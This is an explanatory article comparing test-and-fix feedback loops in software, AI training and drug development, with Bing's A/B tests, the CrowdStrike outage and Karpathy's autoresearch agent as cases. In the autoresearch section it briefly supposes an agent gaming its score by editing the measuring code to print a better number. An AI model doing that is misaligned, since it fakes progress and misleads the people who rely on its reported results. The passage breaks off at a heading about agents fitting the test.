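# Why test cycles are faster and cheaper in software and AI than in laboratory biology and medicine, and what that means for safety

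## What a feedback loop is and what makes one fast, cheap or safe

In engineering and research, a feedback loop is the repeated process of making a change, testing it and using the result to choose the next change. A programmer follows this process when editing a line of code, running the program and editing again, as does a chemist who alters a molecule, gives it to mice and alters it again. The programmer may finish a round in minutes for a few cents. A round of laboratory biology often takes weeks, and human trials of a drug take years and cost millions of dollars.

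These differences affect how quickly people in a field can improve what they make and how much damage a mistake does before anyone corrects it. Speed can reduce that damage or increase it, because a company that can repair its product within an hour can also send a fault to every customer in that time.

Five properties describe a loop:

- Cycle time is the time from choosing a change to having a result that can guide the next one.
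- Cost per test is everything a team spends to get one result: labour, materials, computing and, in trials, patients' care and follow-up.
- Predictive validity is how closely a test's results track the outcome that matters in real use.
- Detection delay is the time between a harmful change reaching users or patients and someone recognising the harm.
- Reversibility is how fully and how quickly people can undo a change after release. In hosted software they do it by rollback, which means returning users to the earlier version.

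### How many tests fit

Cycle time covers more than the test itself. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) builds on a description of product development as a cycle of designing, building, running and analysing, and a delay in any of these steps holds up the next round. In biology, some of the delay is natural, because cells and animals take time to grow, but some is administrative. Malina, an engineer at a biotechnology firm, complains in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* that a laboratory can wait days just for a price quote from an outside testing company. Malina estimates that a full cycle of drug research in mice takes at least two to four weeks and costs more than a thousand dollars, though this figure comes from one practitioner and not a survey.

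Two simple limits follow from cycle time and cost:

successive tests ≤ available time ÷ cycle time

total tests ≤ budget ÷ cost per test

Suppose two teams each have one year and $120,000. The figures here are invented and round.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | one day | one month |
| Cost per test | $10 | $10,000 |
| Successive tests that fit in the year | 365 | 12 |
| Total tests the budget covers | 12,000 | 12 |

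Cheapness and speed are separate advantages. Team A runs out of days long before it runs out of money. A year of daily tests, run one after another, costs it $3,650, and the rest of its budget would cover about 32 tests side by side every day. Team B runs out of time and money together. If it halves its cycle time but not its cost per test, it still gets twelve tests but finishes them in six months. If it halves its cost per test but not its cycle time, it gets 24 tests but still only twelve rounds of learning, with two tests in each.

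### One after another or all at once

A team usually learns more from twelve tests run in succession than from twelve started at the same time, because it can use each result to choose the next test.

Loch and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a simple case. A designer has several candidate solutions, exactly one of which is right, and a test shows with certainty whether a candidate is right. With N equally likely candidates, testing one at a time takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average, because the designer stops on finding the answer. Testing them all at once always takes N. For twelve candidates at Team B's prices, testing one at a time costs an average of $65,000 and takes an average of six and a half months, while testing all at once costs $120,000 and takes one month.

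Whether to test all the candidates at once or one by one depends on how the cost of delay compares with the cost of a test. In the model, a designer with N candidates should test them all at once if one round of delay costs at least N times as much as one test, and one by one if a test costs more than (N + 1)/2 times as much as a round of delay. Between those thresholds, the best plan is to test in batches, starting with the most likely candidates.

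The model probably understates the value of running tests one after another, because a failed test in it only removes one candidate from a fixed list. In real development, a result often suggests a candidate that wasn't on the list, and improvements can build on each other. If each of twelve successful changes makes a program 5% faster than the version before, the twelfth version is about 80% faster than the original. If the twelve changes were instead tested in parallel, each on its own copy of the original, each would show a gain of 5%, and the team would need at least one more test to find out whether the gains combine.

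Finding the cause of a failure also tends to take longer in biology than in software. When a cell culture fails to grow, Malina writes, the biologist may suspect the growth medium, the timing of an ingredient or the temperature in one corner of the incubator, and each round of experiments takes days and may rule out only one possible cause. A software engineer can start checking possible causes of a bug within minutes. The engineer can also inspect the program's internal state as it runs, whereas the biologist often has to destroy the sample to look inside it.

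All this assumes that each result is worth acting on. Loch and colleagues found that imperfect tests reduce what a designer can learn between rounds, which makes large simultaneous batches more attractive. Falling test prices have the same effect. Drug companies once made and tested perhaps five to ten compounds per round, but moved to hundreds or thousands after automation cut the cost. This was sensible as long as the cheaper tests were good enough.

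### Why many poor tests can mislead

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) treated drug discovery as a search for rare successes. They expressed a test's predictive validity as the correlation between a compound's test score and how well it would do in patients, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an exact match. They distinguished this from reliability, which is whether a repeated test gives the same answer. A bigger sample makes a test more reliable, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

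The trouble is that good compounds are rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 compounds out of 100,000 would work in patients, and that a laboratory test passes 90% of the good ones and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. The chemists get 90 good compounds and 4,995 bad ones, so fewer than 2 in every 100 that pass would work in patients. If they test a million compounds instead, they get ten times as many of each and the proportion stays the same. If they find a test that wrongly passes only 0.5% of the bad compounds, the proportion rises to about 15 in 100.

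A team with more compounds can keep only the top scorer, but how much that helps depends on the test's validity, or how closely its scores correlate with real results. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, modelled a search in which one candidate in a thousand is good. With a correlation of 0.95, the best of about 200 candidates has roughly a 20% chance of working, and the best of about 600 has a 45% chance. With a correlation of 0.5, even the best of 2,500 has less than a 5% chance. In another calculation, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helped as much as testing 40 times as many compounds.

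Their historical example is Prontosil, an early antibacterial drug. In the 1930s Gerhard Domagk found it after screening probably no more than several hundred dyes. Around the end of the century, drug companies screened libraries of about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and found nothing comparable. Domagk had tested the dyes in infected mice as well as in bacterial cultures. The dye that led to Prontosil had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because it becomes active only after the body has broken it down, so a cheaper screen without the mice would have missed it.

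The story fits the model but doesn't prove it, since the later chemists were also searching after others had made the easier discoveries. The correlations are also hard to check, because the compounds that a laboratory test rejects almost never reach patients, so nobody learns which of them would have worked. Scannell and colleagues note that it can take years or even decades to find out whether a test was predictive enough. Exactly how many more tests it would take to match the benefit of a better test therefore depends on the model's assumptions, but the direction of the effect is much harder to dispute.

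AI developers face a similar problem called the evaluation gap, which is the difference between how a model scores in tests and how it behaves once deployed.

### How much harm a fault does before anyone corrects it

Some faults get past every test. For those, a third formula gives a rough size of the damage:

expected harm before correction = people exposed per day × chance of harm × (days of detection delay + days of rollback)

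In two invented cases, each person exposed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. A software fault reaches a million new people a day, and the company needs four days to notice it and roll back the software. The expected number of people harmed is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 4, or 4,000. A drug with a hidden side effect reaches a thousand new patients a day, and doctors take four years (1,460 days) to recognise the harm and stop prescribing the drug. The expected number harmed is 1,000 × 0.001 × 1,460, or 1,460.

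So the software company reacted hundreds of times faster but harmed more people, because it operated at a larger scale. To harm no more people than the drug's makers did, it would have had to finish the rollback in about a day and a half. The formula doesn't measure how badly each person is harmed, though, and 4,000 lost documents are much less serious than 1,460 heart attacks.

It also assumes that a rollback ends the harm. This is often nearly true for a hosted service, but a doctor who stops prescribing a drug cannot take back doses that patients have already swallowed. If the injury develops slowly, new cases will appear after the last prescription. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it for everyone. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone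 can download, after releasing it.

Engineers try to shrink every term in the formula. To limit exposure, they use a staged rollout, releasing a change to a small share of users and widening it only if nothing goes wrong. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its handbook on running large services, shows that if a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. In the invented software case, a release to 5% of users would have harmed 200 people over the same four days instead of 4,000. However, a rare fault may not appear in such a small group, and some faults appear only under heavy load. Even a common fault can go unnoticed in the overall average unless engineers compare the new version directly with the old.

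*Are your SLOs realistic?* (Sachto, 2022), a guide to setting reliability targets, separates the delay before a person learns of a problem from the time that person then needs to make users happy again. If the system that collects error records runs five minutes behind, every alert based on those records comes five minutes late. Sachto recommends rolling back first and looking for the cause afterwards, since a rollback restores service whether or not anyone knows the cause. Suspending a drug before anyone understands how it does harm is loosely equivalent, but doctors first have to suspect the drug.

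Sachto's method also includes the frequency of failures. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey reports that speed and stability rise together for most teams, even though a team that releases twenty times a day has many more chances to release something broken. The finding comes from DORA, a research programme on how software teams work. It is a correlation, and good engineers may simply be good at both. But Harvey also suggests, plausibly, that speed helps stability because fast teams can make each change small, and a small change is easier to understand and recover from.

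### The stages a change passes through

A finished product has usually been through several loops, with quick, cheap tests early on and slower, more realistic ones later.

In software the whole path can take less than a day. A programmer writes a change, and an automated system builds the program and tests it. If the tests pass, the system deploys the new version to a small share of real traffic. Engineers or an automatic rule then compare its error rate and speed with the old version's, and either widen the release or roll it back. Google keeps this last check because test environments never match real use exactly, and some defects show up only with real users.

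Building an AI model starts with a much slower stage, pre-training, in which developers collect and clean a huge body of text, images or other data and train the model on it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so nobody repeats it to fix a small fault. The quicker loop comes in post-training, when developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, test it, and repeat until the results satisfy them. Before release, they rely heavily on offline evaluation, which uses prepared tasks or questions without real users, and they check for dangerous abilities. They also build the model into a product, adding features such as web access or a filter for harmful content. After release, they watch how people use the product and update it, mostly by refining the model further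 or changing the surrounding software.

A new drug has the longest path. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell, and it describes the development steps in *The Drug Development Process*. Researchers begin with laboratory and animal studies. Before giving the drug to people, the developer must send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plans. The agency has 30 days to review them and can put the trial on hold.

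Human trials then follow in three phases, which FDA's *Step 3* describes. Phase I trials last several months and involve 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers; researchers look for a tolerable dose and immediate side effects. Phase II trials last from several months to two years and involve up to several hundred patients; researchers look for early signs of effect and gather more safety data. Phase III trials enrol 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years to find out whether the drug helps. If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval, and FDA reviewers examine all the data before deciding. If a chemist changes the molecule at this point to improve it, the result is in effect a new drug, which needs new animal data before anyone can take it.

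Monitoring continues after approval because even a large trial includes far fewer people than will eventually use the drug. Suppose a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 74% chance that none of them is harmed this way. Once a thousand new patients start taking it each day, a case will occur every ten days on average, but the cases will be spread across different hospitals and doctors, so someone has to connect them.

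## Software tested on live users: Bing's experiments and the CrowdStrike outage

Software companies can keep testing a change after they release it. They give it to some users, withhold it from others and compare the two groups, often within hours. Microsoft has done this for years with its search engine, Bing, starting each test with a small share of users. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines all at once, and about 8.5 million computers crashed.

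### An idea that waited six months

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements by adding the line of text beneath them. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that managers had hundreds of other ideas to consider and gave this one a low priority, so nobody acted on it for more than six months. Then an engineer saw that the code would be easy to write and tried the idea in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. Within hours an alarm went off because revenue was suspiciously high, which usually points to a bug such as double billing. This time there was no bug, and the longer headlines had raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without hurting the main measures of user experience.

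At that rate, six months of waiting cost Microsoft roughly $50 million. The code took days and the first result took hours, so nearly all the delay came from people deciding what to try. This case is extreme, though. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of a textbook on online experiments, that Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year but finds a simple change this valuable only once every few years.

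The managers' misjudgment was typical. Kohavi and Thomke report that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Bing and Google have positive results. Across Microsoft, about a third of ideas help, a third make no difference and a third do harm. When experts guess this badly and tests are cheap, it makes sense to test almost everything, and Bing runs about 80% of proposed changes as experiments first. Most of the gains are small, but those that affect revenue have together raised Bing's revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year.

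### How the experiments limit harm

In a simple A/B test, software turns each user's identifier into an effectively random number and uses it to assign the user to the old version or the new one. The user sees the same version on every visit. A holiday or a rival's new product affects both groups alike, so any difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the new version.

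Kohavi (2016) explains in *Online Controlled Experiments* that Bing's engineers start with a low percentage of users and raise it if the results look acceptable. Software checks for large changes in the most important measures within about 15 minutes, and an automatic system shuts down experiments that do serious damage. Suppose a hypothetical service has ten million visitors a day and a new version fails for everyone who receives it. About 1,000 people see the fault if 1% of visitors receive the new version and the system stops it after 15 minutes, compared with ten million if everyone receives it and nobody notices for a day.

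An experiment that survives its first hours usually runs for one or two weeks, because small effects take many users to detect. A common rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × s² ÷ (μ × Δ)²

Here μ is the average of whatever the team is measuring, s is the standard deviation (how much the measurement varies from user to user) and Δ is the smallest proportional change the team wants to detect. If s equals μ, detecting a 10% change takes 1,600 users per group, a 1% change takes 160,000 and a 0.5% change takes 640,000. A team can therefore detect a crash in a small first group, but not a slight worsening.

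Microsoft Office builds this into its staged rollouts. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Velocity*, describe a series of widening groups, with a randomised comparison inside each:

| Group | Users | Duration | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | The feature works, and no bug worsens a key measure by more than about 10% |
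| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | No such bug, and no fall in use of the product |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | The feature has its intended direct effect, and no main measure gets worse |
| General users | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | The feature improves the main measures, or the gains justify the losses |

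Xia and colleagues found that 35% of the rollouts they examined produced a statistically significant change in a key measure, such as the crash rate, in the two employee groups. Of these, 79% showed the change within three days and the rest within seven. They estimated that waiting a second week would have revealed such a change in only another 3% of rollouts. Among outside users, about 30% of rollouts still changed a key measure, mostly by less than 10%, which the smaller employee groups could hardly have detected.

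These are Microsoft employees assessing their own method, and they did not run ordinary staged rollouts alongside it for comparison. The case for adding randomisation is still strong, because an ordinary staged rollout compares the product before and after a release, and day-to-day variation hides any change smaller than about 10%. A randomised comparison can often detect changes of less than 1%.

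Live experiments can also correct a misleading impression from user feedback. When the Word team tried a new default view on Android phones, most of the volunteers who sent comments liked it because it made editing easier. In the experiment, engagement rose only among the about 30% of users who created or edited documents, and fell among those who only read them. Users also switched away from the default view 13% more often within five seconds of opening a document. The team redesigned the feature.

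### Why one more test costs almost nothing

The platform is expensive. In 2017 Microsoft's experimentation team had more than 80 people, according to Kohavi and Thomke, and Microsoft also needed systems to record what users did and process the data. Once the platform is built, software assigns users to test groups, collects the results and calculates the statistics, so an engineer who wants to test a feature mainly has to write it.

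Experiments can also share users. *A/B Testing at Scale* (Dmitriev, 2016) reports that Bing ran about 300 to 500 experiments at any one time, and that a single user might be in more than 30 of them. With two versions in each experiment, 30 experiments produce over a billion possible versions of Bing. The effect of each experiment can still be measured because the platform assigns users separately for each one, so people with the new headlines are no more likely than anyone else to have the new font. Every night the software checks all pairs of experiments for interference. Kohavi reports that it finds at most about two cases a week, usually caused by bugs.

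Patients could hardly join thirty drug trials at once, and each new trial has to recruit its own patients and pay for their care, whereas Bing's next experiment can use the same visitors as the last. By 2014 the platform could run as many tests as Microsoft's engineers could supply, and the number of tests was limited by the time they needed to write new features.

Cheap tests bring more false alarms and false successes. One of Bing's most important measures is the number of sessions per user, or how often people come back to search. Kohavi says that only two in 10,000 experiments improve it. Under the usual statistical threshold, about 250 in 10,000 useless changes will look like improvements by chance, so nearly all apparent successes on this measure are false. Microsoft therefore repeats surprising experiments. When slightly darker text colours seemed to help people find results faster,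 the company ran the test again on 32 million users and got a similar answer.

Kohavi also advises against putting many changes into one experiment. If each new feature has a 10% chance of a serious fault, a bundle of seven has a 52% chance of containing at least one. Bundling saves little when tests are cheap, and it makes the cause of a failure harder to find.

### What a two-week test cannot see

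Microsoft wants people to still be using Bing in several years, but its experiments have to finish in days or weeks. Its engineers therefore need an early measure that predicts the later outcome, which medical researchers would call a surrogate endpoint. A poorly chosen measure can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Kohavi and Thomke point out that worse search results make people search more and click on more advertisements, so searches and revenue both rise until users leave for another search engine. Bing's staff decided instead to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user.

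Users may also behave differently once a change is familiar. Dmitriev reports that Bing found little or no difference between short-term and long-term effects in its long-running experiments, but Google found substantial learning effects when it varied the number and quality of advertisements. Longer tests would not entirely solve the problem, because the people still present at the end differ from the average user.

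Some harms spread to the comparison group. If a new version gradually uses up the memory of a server that handles both groups, the service slows down equally for everyone, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the problem. Something similar happened when Facebook hid positive posts from some users. Those users then wrote fewer positive posts themselves, which affected friends in both groups. A comparison also can't reveal a harm that nobody measures, which mattered when OpenAI ran A/B tests of a ChatGPT update in 2025.

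### How one CrowdStrike file crashed millions of machines

Microsoft can roll Bing back on its own computers, but CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs on its customers' machines. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor for attacks but an error can crash the whole machine.

New versions of CrowdStrike's Falcon program went through extensive tests, including those Microsoft requires for certification. Between versions, the company sent out small files of detection rules so that Falcon could respond quickly to new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code, and did not release them in stages.

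CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the program since February. The company had introduced a new type of rule for detecting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. If a rule made Falcon look for a 21st value, Falcon would read memory beyond the end of the list.

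For five months, no rule required Falcon to look up the missing value in the 21st field. All 12 automated test cases that developers had chosen used a wildcard there, which matches anything. The stress test and the first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used a wildcard in that field, and those first rules worked normally.

On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which had a specific condition in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had passed both rules because it compared them with the written definition, which also listed 21 fields. CrowdStrike did not test the new rules in the part of Falcon that would run them. Once the file reached a customer's computer, Falcon tried to read the missing 21st value at the next relevant notification from Windows, and the computer crashed.

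More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because none would have tested the 21st field. The tests were reliable in Scannell and Bosley's sense, because they gave the same result each time, but they had little predictive validity for a rule that used the 21st field. One test with a specific value in that field would have exposed the fault.

A very small release would also have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Withdrawing it within 78 minutes was fast by most standards, but 8.5 million machines crashed, an average of about 109,000 for each minute of delay. If the company had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited, at most 85,000 would have crashed. Even a few hundred computers, as in the first stage at Microsoft Office, would probably have been enough,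 because the fault was severe and appeared quickly.

CrowdStrike had only a weak reason to rush this update. Security companies have a reason to hurry, since customers remain exposed to a new attack until the rules for detecting it arrive. But CrowdStrike described this update as part of regular operations, meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would have done little harm.

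Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it didn't repair the others. Falcon's kernel component loads early when Windows starts, so an affected computer could restart, read the bad file and crash again before it downloaded a corrected one. Often, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days later. In the harm formula's terms, detection and withdrawal took just over an hour, but many customers waited days for the damage to end.

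Estimates of the financial loss are rough, and few of the affected businesses have published their losses. VWO's *A Product Team Guide to Safe Feature Releases Using Progressive Rollouts* puts the worldwide cost at more than $10 billion, including $500 million for Delta Air Lines. VWO sells tools for A/B testing and staged releases, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Its total averages about $1,200 per machine, which is plausible because some of the machines ran airports and hospitals.

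CrowdStrike then added protections at several points:

- By 25 July, engineers had added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. By 27 July, the tool that builds Falcon was also checking the number of fields.
- Automated tests now try a specific value in every field, and the company tests every new rule before release, not just the first of each type.
- New rules go to a small group of machines first and then to successively larger ones, with a pause after each step to look for crashes and other problems.
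- Customers can choose where and when to accept rule updates.

CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code. The check on the list would have prevented this crash, but the staged release is probably more valuable because it also limits damage from faults nobody has thought of.

### Does a fault cost more the later someone finds it?

Programmers often say that a fault costs ten or a hundred times more to fix if they find it late. The idea goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who published early figures in 1976 and a widely copied chart in 1981. The chart used data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, and showed the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before the customer received the program. Boehm found that the cost rose much less in small projects.

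*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) found surprisingly little evidence for the rule. Most later writers were repeating Boehm's book or its sequels. One NASA report listed nine supposed studies of the effect, but only Boehm's had real data from multiple projects, and several of the others used invented examples. Some newer work did find steep increases, but Menzies and colleagues could not obtain the underlying data.

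They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their working time and the faults they found. A typical design error took 11 minutes to fix if developers found it while reviewing the design, and 13 minutes if they found it in tests of the whole system. For mistakes about what the program was supposed to do, the typical time rose from 13 minutes at the first review to 24 in system tests, but the times varied so much that the increase could have been due to chance. The only statistically clear increase was threefold, for planning errors that developers found when testing individual parts of the program.

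This is good evidence against a universal hundredfold rule, but the median team had only six people and the median project lasted only about two months. All the teams also used a method that requires frequent reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the paper's authors. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, so they cannot show what happens when a fault reaches users.

The CrowdStrike case suggests that the rule doesn't separate the cost of repairing a fault from the cost of the damage it causes. The repair was cheap even at the latest possible stage, and engineers wrote the check on the number of fields on the day of the crash, but the damage to customers was enormous. A fault that Bing discovers through live users has also escaped every earlier test, but it may cost almost nothing if only 1% of users receive it for 15 minutes. The cost of a late fault depends far more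 on how many people it reaches and how easily the company can undo it than on how long it has been in the code.

### More code, delivered faster

AI coding tools make this more important, because they let teams produce changes faster. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people who work in technology. Respondents who used AI more reported that their teams delivered more software, but also that their releases were less stable. Google Cloud notes that DORA had also found the loss of stability the year before, but not the gain in delivery.

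The survey also linked greater AI use with better code, according to a list of its findings that RedMonk quotes. Both this and the finding on stability could be true, because the total number of failures can rise even as each change gets better, if teams release many more changes or combine them into larger ones. Respondents may also have overrated their own code. These are correlations in what people reported about their work, so they can't show that AI caused the failures. The tools have also improved a great deal since 2025.

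Earlier DORA research found that speed and stability usually rise together, which Harvey attributed to fast teams making small changes. AI could weaken that link if it encourages programmers to submit more code at once than their colleagues can review. DeBellis and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. A team that releases in stages and can roll back within minutes can try more AI-written changes with less risk. For a team that sends each change to every customer at once, writing changes faster will mostly create more chances to repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

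## An AI agent that runs five-minute training experiments

An AI agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs, can write code, test it, read the result and choose the next change. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early OpenAI employee, released autoresearch, a small program in which an agent does this with the code that trains another, much smaller language model.

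### One round, step by step

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes three files that matter. One prepares the data and contains the test, and the agent may not change it. Another holds the small model and its training procedure, about 630 lines of code, and the agent may change anything in it. The last is a page of instructions in ordinary language, which a person writes. The agent then repeats four steps:

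1. It edits the training file, for example by making the model wider or changing how fast it learns.
2. It runs the file, which trains a new model from scratch for exactly five minutes.
3. It reads one score, validation bits per byte, which measures how well the new model predicts text that it did not see in training.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it if not.

The program calculates the score from the probability p that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The loss for that piece is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three.

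bits per byte = total loss in bits ÷ size of the text in bytes

A lower score is better. Uncompressed text uses eight bits per byte, so a model that scores 1 bit per byte could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size. Measuring per byte also allows a fair comparison between models that split text into pieces of different lengths.

The fixed time limit makes different kinds of change comparable on the same machine. A larger model may learn more from each example, but it gets through fewer examples in five minutes, so it does better only if the extra learning per example outweighs the loss of examples. The limit also allows about 12 runs an hour, or 100 overnight.

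In the best-known trial, Karpathy left an agent running for two days. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which together made a larger model train 11% faster. Its success rate of about 3% was well below the 10% to 20% at Bing, but the agent wrote the code itself and each failed experiment took only a few minutes.

### What a run costs

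The autoresearch program needs one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training. Karpathy tested it on an Nvidia H100, which rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, five minutes cost about 25 cents.

Using the agent adds very little to the cost. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented computers, had Claude Code manage about 910 autoresearch experiments and estimated that the agent cost about $9, or one cent per experiment.

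Karpathy's two-day trial probably cost more per run. At 12 runs an hour, a single GPU would have finished only 576 of the 700 experiments in two days, and Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reports that Karpathy was also running a bigger version on eight H100s. If the experiments ran on that machine, they cost about $1,130 at November's price, or $1.60 each. The 11% gain saves about $5 each time someone trains the larger model, so the search would pay for itself only after about 220 trainings. Its value depends on whether similar gains appear in far more expensive runs, since 11% of a $100 million training run is $11 million.

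In SkyPilot's experiment, an agent with 16 GPUs could run many tests at once. It tried six model widths at the same time and knew after five minutes which was best. It reached its best score in about 8 hours, against an estimated 72 for a search on one GPU. But the faster search used about 128 GPU-hours, 78% more computing than the slower one. This is the trade-off between time and cost that Loch and colleagues described. SkyPilot has a commercial interest in parallel runs and only simulated the slower search, so the ninefold speed-up is a rough figure.

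The gains shrank quickly. The first 200 or so experiments lowered the score by 0.022, from 1.003 to 0.981. The next 500 lowered it by another 0.007, and the last 210 barely lowered it.

### Is this better than ordinary automated search?

Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, methods that AI companies have used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that those methods mostly search within limits set by people, while an agent can read papers, learn from earlier results and write any code.

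Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on autoresearch in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They compared nine methods, giving each 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeating every search three times. Most methods could adjust only 14 settings, such as the model's depth and learning rates, but one agent could rewrite the training file freely, as in Karpathy's version. All started from a score of about 0.991.

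| Method | Average best score | Standard deviation across three searches | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE (classical) | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen 27B editing code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random choice of settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
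| Qwen 27B adjusting 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE estimates which settings tend to give good scores and tries more like them. CMA-ES samples settings from a promising region and moves that region towards the better results. Both did well partly because they learned to avoid settings that would make the program run out of memory. Qwen, a much smaller model than Opus, did worse than random choice when it could adjust only the 14 settings, because it barely changed them from their starting values.

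Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents fall short of the best classical methods. That is too strong for Opus 4.6, because its gap to TPE is 0.0002 and repeated searches with either method differed by about ten times as much. The comparison favoured the classical methods in one way, because people had to choose sensible ranges for the 14 settings, but it helped the language models by leaving the time they took to respond out of the 24 hours. Stronger models have appeared since.

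The hybrid did best. CMA-ES proposes every experiment, but in 30% of cases it passes its current estimates to a language model, which nearly always replaces the proposal with its own. This suggests that much of what the early agents did was ordinary tuning, which a statistical method that needs little compute can do about as well, and that the agent adds most when it brings in outside knowledge.

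Karpathy gave an example of such knowledge on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. For a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. The agent produced more tuning changes and also new components for the network, some of which helped, and the larger model's training time fell from 1.8 hours to 1.65.

### Several agents and a shared record

An agent can also learn from other agents' failures. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave groups of five or ten agents separate specialities, such as data or model design, and a shared log of every attempt. Over 1,197 experiments, with no human choosing or repairing any of them, the agents improved three public training programs:

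- In a contest to train the best model that fits in 16 megabytes, they lowered bits per byte by 0.81%.
- On a small language model with a fixed training time, they raised the average score on a set of tests from 0.162 to 0.224, or 38.7%.
- On an image classifier that had to stay at least 96% accurate, they cut training time by 4.59%.

The 38.7% gain came partly from speeding up one calculation. An agent found that it was running slowly and switched to a faster version, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text.

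Ning and colleagues then varied the arrangement of agents in the 16-megabyte contest, with 200 experiments each time. Ten specialists achieved a 0.73% improvement, ten agents without specialities 0.60% and a single agent 0.52%. Agents that couldn't see the log of earlier results achieved only 0.33% and found three improvements, against 16 for the specialists with the log. Each arrangement had just one run, so the smaller differences could be luck, but the benefit of the log is large and makes sense, because agents without it run tests in parallel and learn nothing between rounds.

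The agents could not touch the code that measured the results. Otherwise, an agent could have improved its score by printing a better number.

### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

Karpathy's 20 changes came from a 12-layer model but also worked on a 24-layer one, cutting training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). This is the time a machine with eight H100s takes to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on an average of 22 tests, according to the underlying project's documentation on Mintlify. Because the changes helped on a deeper model and on a different measure from the one the agent had been optimising, the result is good evidence for the package as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

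Other findings did not carry over to a larger model. One of the first changes that Karpathy's agent kept on a small model was to halve the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update), which allows more updates in five minutes. SkyPilot's agent did the same. But a month earlier, Karpathy had found that a larger model, trained for nearly three hours, needed twice the batch size tuned for the 12-layer model. Doubling it had cut training time by 5%.

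Even a small difference in training length can change how settings rank. SkyPilot's agent had access to two types of GPU, one of which completed about 9% more training updates in five minutes. A learning-rate setting that sometimes did better than others on the slower type consistently did worse on the faster one. The agent therefore screened ideas on the slower GPUs and retested the best two or three on the faster ones.

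This is the problem of predictive validity that Scannell and Bosley found in drug screening. A five-minute run favours changes that help a model learn quickly at first, including some that would hold it back later. One reader on Hacker News raised this worry, and another suggested projecting each run's learning curve forward and occasionally giving rejected ideas a longer run. Karpathy plans to test ideas on small models and promote the best ones through successively larger sizes, which works as long as most good ideas pass the first stage. Even the 24-layer model costs less than $50 to train, so it is tiny by the standards of leading AI laboratories.

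### Does the agent end up fitting the test?

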